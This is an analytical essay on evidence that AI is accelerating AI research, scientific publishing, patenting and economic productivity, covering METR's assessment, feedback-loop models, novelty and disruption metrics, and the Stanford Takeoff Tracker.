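OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, estimates that the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

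Doubling the share of tasks that agents can complete does far less than double the pace of research. Suppose a project consists of 50 short tasks that take 3 hours each, 50 long tasks that take 7 hours each, and 500 hours of waiting for experiments to run. Agents then take over all the short tasks, but someone has to spend half an hour checking each one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 150 hours | 25 hours (checking) |
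| Long tasks | 350 hours | 350 hours |
| Waiting for experiments | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Whole project | 1,000 hours | 875 hours |

In this example, agents do half the tasks, but the project moves only about 14% faster (1,000 ÷ 875 = 1.14). Computing power limits the gain, just as the need for patients limits AI in drug development. The example may be too pessimistic, since researchers could use the time they save to design better experiments or run several projects at once.

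Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend heavily on assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa examined what that implies for research. If each project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each took half of a researcher's time, the output of both could at most double, even if writing code took no time. An eightfold rise therefore means that the proportions changed or that much of the new code is less valuable. In a standard economic model that lets researchers substitute code for other work, each researcher would be about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight).

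Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good as the old. The pace of research as a whole would rise less, because it also depends on computing power. If computing power accounted for half of research output and stayed the same, a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output would speed up research about 1.7-fold. Others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions, and one commenter said their company now tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

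Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. In a spring survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ. For example, a researcher may use AI to build in minutes a data display that would have taken days by hand, but that they would never have bothered to build without AI.

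Controlled trials have the opposite bias. When METR tried to compare developers' speed with and without AI in early 2026, 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to read METR's twofold figure, which comes from well-specified tasks, as a doubling across all tasks. It doesn't contradict the rise from 23% to 46%, which is fast by ordinary standards.

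### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove private information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR found nothing obvious that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding. Readers cannot check it because Anthropic redacted much of the analysis of bottlenecks.

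In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary and safer. The safety argument has some merit, since publishing methods for faster research would speed up everyone, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic from competitors and critics.

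An earlier report shows how much a public version can leave out. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed that threshold.

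Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. A firm about to sell shares, as Anthropic was when METR's assessment came out, may want investors to believe that its progress is accelerating. A firm with a safety threshold may prefer a number just below it. Rivals and regulators give companies further reasons to hide some results and publicise others. So one can't adjust every company figure in the same direction.

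METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR is funded by donations. That independence is valuable, but METR could enter Anthropic only because the company invited it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check even simple dates. Anthropic announced that it had moved its next pretraining run from November to January, but nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the run begin.

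Outsiders could ask AI companies for a few records that would reveal little about their methods. The most useful would be the date, training compute and benchmark scores of every large model a company trains, including failed and unreleased ones. Outsiders could calculate research productivity if they also had yearly totals for research staff and for computing used for experiments. A company could also report how many tasks it assigned to AI agents, who chose the tasks and who judged the results. OpenAI says that laboratories should have to report such indicators, and Kaplan favours outside auditors based inside companies. An auditor could confirm the figures without publishing the details behind them.

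### Would faster research feed on itself?

The argument for a self-reinforcing speed-up assumes that AI has become able to do all of AI research. More efficient software would then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further. Forethought weighs this feedback loop against diminishing returns.

Which force wins depends on a single number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. In a simplified version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes

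2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. The top of the fraction is the extra effort the next doubling needs, and the 2 below it reflects the doubled number of AI researchers. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. If r is 1, the pace holds steady. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long. Starting from six months, roughly Forethought's estimate of the current doubling time, the next would take 4.2 months and the one after that 3. The formula would then pack infinitely many doublings into about 20 months, which means that something outside the model has to stop it.

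The argument can hold even when research productivity is falling. Transistors per chip doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That gives chips an r of nearly five, even though each percentage gain took more people. Forethought compared the same two growth rates for AI software and concluded that r is probably above 1. The estimate is uncertain because it measures effort by the number of human researchers, who also had growing amounts of computing power for experiments.

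The main objection to the idea that AI could rapidly speed up its own development is that computing power and training time would limit it. With a fixed number of chips, a million AI researchers would have to share the computing power that a thousand people use for experiments today, and each new model would still take months to train. Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so these limits would slow the process without necessarily stopping it. But researchers often need to test an idea at full scale to learn whether it works at that scale, and being able to run more small experiments helps less with that.

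Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment could not test whether the same holds for the largest models. If it does, AI systems that do research would need to get better at finding, filtering or writing training data as well as at designing models.

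Nothing published so far shows AI systems improving AI on their own. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, and OpenAI still describes people as central to its work. A one-time doubling in the pace of progress would be a large gain, but a self-reinforcing process would keep raising the pace. By nostalgebraist's reading of the sparse data, Anthropic's progress has been roughly linear since late 2025. A second clear rise in the pace in 2027, without a matching increase in computing power or a new training method, would be much stronger evidence of feedback than the first rise.

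## Papers, patents and economic growth

If AI is speeding up invention in general, not just in a few fields, the total number of papers and patents should rise, and eventually economic growth should too. The number of papers should rise first, because a scientist who writes faster can post an extra one within months. But it is also the easiest of the three to raise without discovering anything.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

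*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues, is the largest study of AI's use across science. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team left out computer science and mathematics, where much of the work develops AI instead of applying it. A language model read titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the results mainly concern older kinds of machine learning.

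Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

These gaps do not measure how much AI itself contributed. Talented or well-funded scientists may adopt it sooner, and prolific scientists have more chances to use it at least once. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage among scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it. Some of their estimates also changed greatly from the first version of the study, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024).

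| | 2024 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Share that used AI | 1.57% | 0.75% |
| Yearly papers by AI users | 1.7 times as many | 3 times as many |
| Yearly citations | 3.2 times as many | 4.8 times as many |
| Time saved before leading a project | 4 years | 1.4 years |
| Range of topics | 5.0% narrower | 4.6% narrower |
| Citations among follow-up papers | 24% fewer | 22% fewer |

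The last two rows, which concern science as a whole rather than individual careers, hardly changed. To measure the range of topics, the team turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. They then took equal-sized batches of papers with and without AI and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its furthest paper. This distance was 4.6% shorter for the AI papers, which clustered in areas with plenty of data. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also less likely to cite one another.

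The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so the usual summary, that AI is narrowing science, overstates the result. AI papers are also only 0.75% of the total, which could hardly narrow science as a whole. Papers about neural networks share a vocabulary, which may place their points closer together whatever their subject. The result does fit the pattern in protein structures and materials, where AI has done best with large collections of reliable data.

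Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared the novelty of 697,551 papers that used AI with that of 430,165 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024, controlling for field, year, team size and other features. They measured two kinds of novelty. A paper has high "recombinant" novelty if it cites journals that are rarely cited together. It has "object" novelty if it introduces a phrase that no earlier paper used and at least one later paper reuses.

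| Compared with papers without AI | In the top tenth for recombinant novelty | Introduces a lasting new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 16 points more likely | 5 points more likely |
| Papers that apply an existing AI model | 19 points | 2 points |
| Papers that adapt a model to their problem | 12 points | 10 points |

Ding and colleagues also combined novelty and citations into a creativity score. AI papers were about 5 to 12 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth, depending on the version of the score.

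The recombinant advantage comes partly from the use of AI itself, because a biologist who uses a neural network will usually cite computer science journals alongside biology ones, whether or not the findings are surprising. New phrases are a better sign of new ideas, and papers that only apply an existing model have just a small advantage in introducing them. Before adjustment for field, team size and other factors, papers without AI were slightly more likely to introduce a new phrase.

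A paper can be unusual for its field even if AI papers are similar to each other. The first team to use image recognition to diagnose skin cancer combined two distant fields, but so did the teams that copied the idea.

Crowding has also increased within computer science. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and measured how unequally researchers spread their attention across keywords, with 0 meaning perfectly evenly. The figure stayed flat until 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33. AI was the destination for 54% of researchers' moves between the main branches of computer science.

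Lu and colleagues found that each breakthrough brought a burst of new ideas, then a decline steeper than the previous one. This looks more like a series of one-time gains than a lasting change in the rate of new ideas. But they counted nouns as ideas, so they may have been measuring changes in fashionable vocabulary. They also say the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion.

### What language models did to writing

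Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify signs of AI writing, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the two versions. They then searched newer abstracts for those signs and counted an author as an AI adopter from the first paper that showed them.

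After authors adopted AI, their output rose relative to that of similar authors who had not. The increase was 36% on arXiv (mathematics, physics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law). Gains ranged from 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This difference suggests that much of the benefit came from easier writing in English, which helps people publish work they have already done but does not produce discoveries.

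The study may overstate the gain. If an author happens to post five papers in a few months, the detector has five chances to flag one, so a busy period can look like the result of adoption. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on output, and do not claim to have shown that adoption caused the gain. On the other hand, their data end before much stronger models arrived.

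They also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex language were more likely to get through peer review, but among papers with such signs, they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading AI conference. Editors can no longer rely on polished prose as a rough guide to quality.

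If AI had made research itself more productive, each paper might contain more results. In June 2026 Brand counted figures, tables, theorems and similar formal results, and found no increase per paper. The error rate in mathematical theorems had not fallen since 2022 either. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI, so language models may have affected open research mainly by creating more research about language models. Brand did this analysis before most of 2026's rise in mathematics papers.

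Some of the growth is of poor quality. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one made-up reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. They conclude that measures of research productivity no longer move together, since paper counts, citations, and the speed of writing and coding have risen with AI, but novelty and breakthroughs have not shown similar gains. Their claim about novelty and breakthroughs is the weaker one, because the studies they cite for it date from 2011 to 2023 and could not have detected an effect of recent AI.

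### The disruption index

Researchers have tried to measure the importance of papers by how others cite them. The best-known attempt, the disruption index, is based on the assumption that a breakthrough makes earlier work unnecessary, so later authors cite the breakthrough but not the papers it built on.

To calculate it for one paper, take all the papers from the next five years that cite it or any of its references. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

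disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Suppose ten later papers cite the new paper, its references or both. If six cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. If two cite only the new paper and six cite both, the index is −0.4, which means that later authors treat the paper as an addition to earlier work. The index can range from −1 to 1.

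In a 2023 *Nature* study of almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had, on average, become less disruptive over several decades. Many people took this as evidence that science was slowing down. The data end in 2010, before modern AI, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging AI's effect.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blamed the decline on faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it. A bug in the plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with that score from one of the original charts, although the averages still included them. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of the papers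 listed without references and found that 93% had some.

Such errors alone can create a decline. Suppose that papers with complete records always average 0.02, and that the share with missing references falls from 10% to 2% as databases improve. The overall average drops from about 0.12 to 0.04, even though the research has not changed. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

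In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that their critics had used a worse database. About a fifth of the entries that Park and colleagues could check were not research. These included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which would not be expected to have references. Even in that database, with all entries that lacked references excluded, the disruptiveness of papers fell by an average of 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. The original study's database contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, and it listed references correctly for 45 of those 48.

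Given this reply, missing references are unlikely to explain the whole decline, though the size of the decline clearly depends on the data and the method. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists studies by other researchers who also found declines, in fields from physics to radiology. Some of these studies use measures designed to allow for changes in how authors cite.

Growth in the number of papers can also lower the index. In the first example, if 32 papers instead of two cited only the references, the index would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, even though later authors treated the new paper exactly as before. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) separates this effect from real changes in how later papers cite earlier work. Park and colleagues report that the index still falls when they leave out R.

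*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) raises the deeper objection that citing is a complicated social practice, so the index does not capture what people normally mean by disruption. If so, the index could not settle whether science has become less innovative, even with perfect data.

### The production-progress paradox

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that more papers may hold science back. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress stayed constant or slowed by the measures they review. They call this the production-progress paradox.

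Their evidence includes the decline in disruption, the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, and two comparisons based on Nobel Prizes. Scientists who compared prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the early ones about as important as the later ones. In 1970, about 90% of the prize-winning work was less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. Either major discoveries have become rarer or it now takes longer to recognise them.

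Narayanan and Kapoor admit that each measure has flaws. The disruption index, for example, does not count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive. This is a serious weakness for judging AI, since the index could miss similar breakthroughs. They also accept that the slowdown is clearer relative to the money and people involved than in total, so research productivity may have slowed more than progress itself.

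The main argument is that scientists can read only so many papers a year. When far more appear, readers turn to the famous ones, and an unfamiliar idea has less chance of being noticed. On this argument, producing papers faster does little to speed up progress, because readers' attention is the limit.

They expect AI to cause other problems too. Misuse of machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A model that predicts well can also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding more and more small circles to the orbits, and better predictions alone would not have shown them that the Earth moves.

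The best reply came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who pointed out that the essay describes AI like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it disputes are about much more capable systems. This reply has become stronger since then. When OpenAI's model found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, the exponent was a direct measure of progress, so nobody had to infer it from a count of papers.

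Some evidence also counts against the argument about attention. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited slightly newer work than before, and no more of the already famous papers. They were also 12% more likely to cite books. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, people who came to arXiv from Bing began to open a wider range of material than people who came from Google. So AI search seems to help scientists find obscure work. Yet Hao and colleagues found that citations to AI papers were more concentrated on a few star papers than citations to other papers were. This is compatible with the evidence on AI search because it describes which AI papers attract attention, rather than what AI users read.

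The essay's concern about errors still applies to stronger AI in fields where checking claims takes laboratory time, because having many plausible papers makes it harder to choose which claims to test.

### What patents can show

Patents should be a better measure of invention than papers, because a patent has to describe something new and useful. But most statistics on "AI patents" count inventions in AI, such as a new way to run a chatbot, rather than inventions that people made with AI's help, such as a better battery.

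IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports that 107,279 AI patents were granted worldwide in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier. In the United States, though, AI grants were about 7% below their 2023 level. Patent activity in generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, has tripled in two years, according to IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026).

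Total patenting across all fields would be a better indicator, and it has not risen. IFI CLAIMS (2026), a company that compiles patent data, reports that US patent applications fell by 9% in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019. Grants fell slightly, from 324,064 to 323,272.

These patent figures are only weak evidence that AI is not producing inventions, because patent data lag behind invention. Patent offices normally keep an application secret for about 18 months and take longer to decide on it. The applications that became public in 2025 date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the patents granted that year are generally older. Few inventions from 2026 will appear in these figures before 2028.

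Some AI companies also prefer to keep their methods secret rather than patent them. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed 27 US applications in 2025 and Anthropic seven, while Samsung filed 682 for AI alone. No one can patent a theorem, so most of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models discovered in mathematics will never appear in patent records.

It is also hard to tell which inventions AI helped to make. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) discusses how much a person must contribute to count as the inventor when AI helps. In November 2025 the US patent office withdrew its earlier guidance on this question and described generative AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment or software, according to Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*. Applicants who see AI that way have little reason to mention that they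 used it.

Patent counts can also rise for reasons other than invention. Inventors in China published more than 43,000 generative AI patent families (sets of filings for the same invention) in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous ten years combined, according to WIPO (2026), the UN agency for intellectual property. But Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) notes that only about 9% of all generative AI filings in 2025 covered two or more jurisdictions. Protection abroad costs extra, so owners tend to seek it for inventions they expect to be valuable. Still, Chinese applicants usually file at home, and many of these inventions are too new for foreign filings, so the low share does not prove that the rest are worthless.

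Counts of AI patents also depend on how they are defined. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) used a language model to classify patents by their text and found a broader set of AI inventions than the US patent office's categories capture, especially where AI is combined with another technology. It also found that financial markets in both countries value AI patents more highly than other patents, so the boom in AI patents probably reflects some inventions of real value. The boom shows that companies are investing in AI, but it doesn't show that AI is producing their inventions.

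### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

New ideas matter economically when they let people produce more or better things with the same resources. In a 2021 paper, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make growth accelerate without a clear limit. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near.

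The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* updates three of the six tests every month for the United States. In the table, capital means things like machines, buildings and software.

| Nordhaus's sign of a singularity | In the tracker? |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | No, because timely estimates are hard to make |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
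| Capital grows faster than output | No, because the ratio could move either way |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | No, because it is hard to measure |

The fourth test is ambiguous because companies may first build a lot of equipment that does not yet produce much. If automation then succeeds, each machine would produce more and the ratio of capital to output would fall.

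The lab has added other measures, including energy use and interest rates, for a total of 12 indicators. It included interest rates because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates.

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It also estimates how long departures from the line tend to last, since one unusual quarter often follows another. It then simulates many possible histories with the same properties to get a range of values that could arise without any takeoff, and compares the indicator's average over the past year with that range. An average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values counts as strong evidence of takeoff, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, one at or below the 20th as evidence against takeoff, and anything else as neutral.

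In June 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff.

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share of income along supply chains |
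| Against | None |

If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, chance alone would produce on average 0.6 strong readings, 1.8 mild, 7.2 neutral and 2.4 against. The actual readings were 2 strong, 3 mild, 7 neutral and 0 against, which leans slightly towards takeoff. But the indicators are not independent, since several would rise together if companies simply bought more computers.

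The strong readings are also weaker evidence than they sound, because the lab centres the simulated range on the trend's level in 2010 instead of extending the old trend past 2019. An indicator that was already rising can therefore score well just by staying up. Suppose capital's share of income was 35% in 2010 and had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 39.8% in 2026, but the lab would compare it with a range centred on 35%, so it could score as strong without speeding up. The lab's notes describe both strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend, so neither shows the break in trend that would point to AI.

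The productivity indicators matter most for invention, and they were neutral. But the tracker tests for explosive growth, a much higher threshold than AI becoming a major source of invention. Acemoglu forecasts a gain in total factor productivity of at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small for the tracker to detect.

### Why productivity can mislead

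Total factor productivity could stay flat for years even during a surge of invention. The simplest reason is delay, since a drug that AI designs in 2026 may not reach patients until the mid-2030s.

The surge may also be concentrated in a small part of the economy. A 50% rise in productivity over ten years would transform an industry, but if that industry produces 2% of national output, the rise adds only about 1% to national output over the decade. That is about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is easily lost among the ordinary fluctuations in growth.

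New technology can even lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units, and it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. The same 100 workers now produce 95 units, although the firm is building something valuable. Blekhman compares the present with the "productivity paradox" of earlier computing, when companies invested heavily in computers long before the gains appeared in the statistics.

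Measured output misses some of the gains from invention. A more accurate hurricane forecast can save lives, but it adds little to output because most people get it free. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add practically nothing. This is the problem behind Nordhaus's sixth test, and the Stanford lab hopes to include it later with a broader measure of economic benefits.

Productivity could also rise without a surge of invention. Economists divide growth in output per hour, or labour productivity, into two parts:

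labour productivity growth = total factor productivity growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked

If capital's share of income is 40% and data-centre building raises capital per hour worked by 3%, labour productivity rises by 1.2% even without new ideas. Electricity generation and computing equipment would rise too, regardless of what the computers were used for. Three of the tracker's five positive readings (equipment, software and electricity) could therefore reflect investment in AI more than inventions by AI.

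Total factor productivity is meant to exclude the effect of extra capital, but does so imperfectly. In a boom, firms run their existing machines for longer, and the extra output can look like greater efficiency. AI can also raise productivity by doing familiar work more cheaply. A company that uses it to answer customers' questions may need fewer hours of labour without having invented a new product.

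Faster economic growth would be better evidence of invention by AI if it began in industries that use AI's discoveries, such as drug-making or materials, than if it began in industries that only buy AI services. The evidence would be stronger still if the faster growth continued after spending on data centres levelled off.
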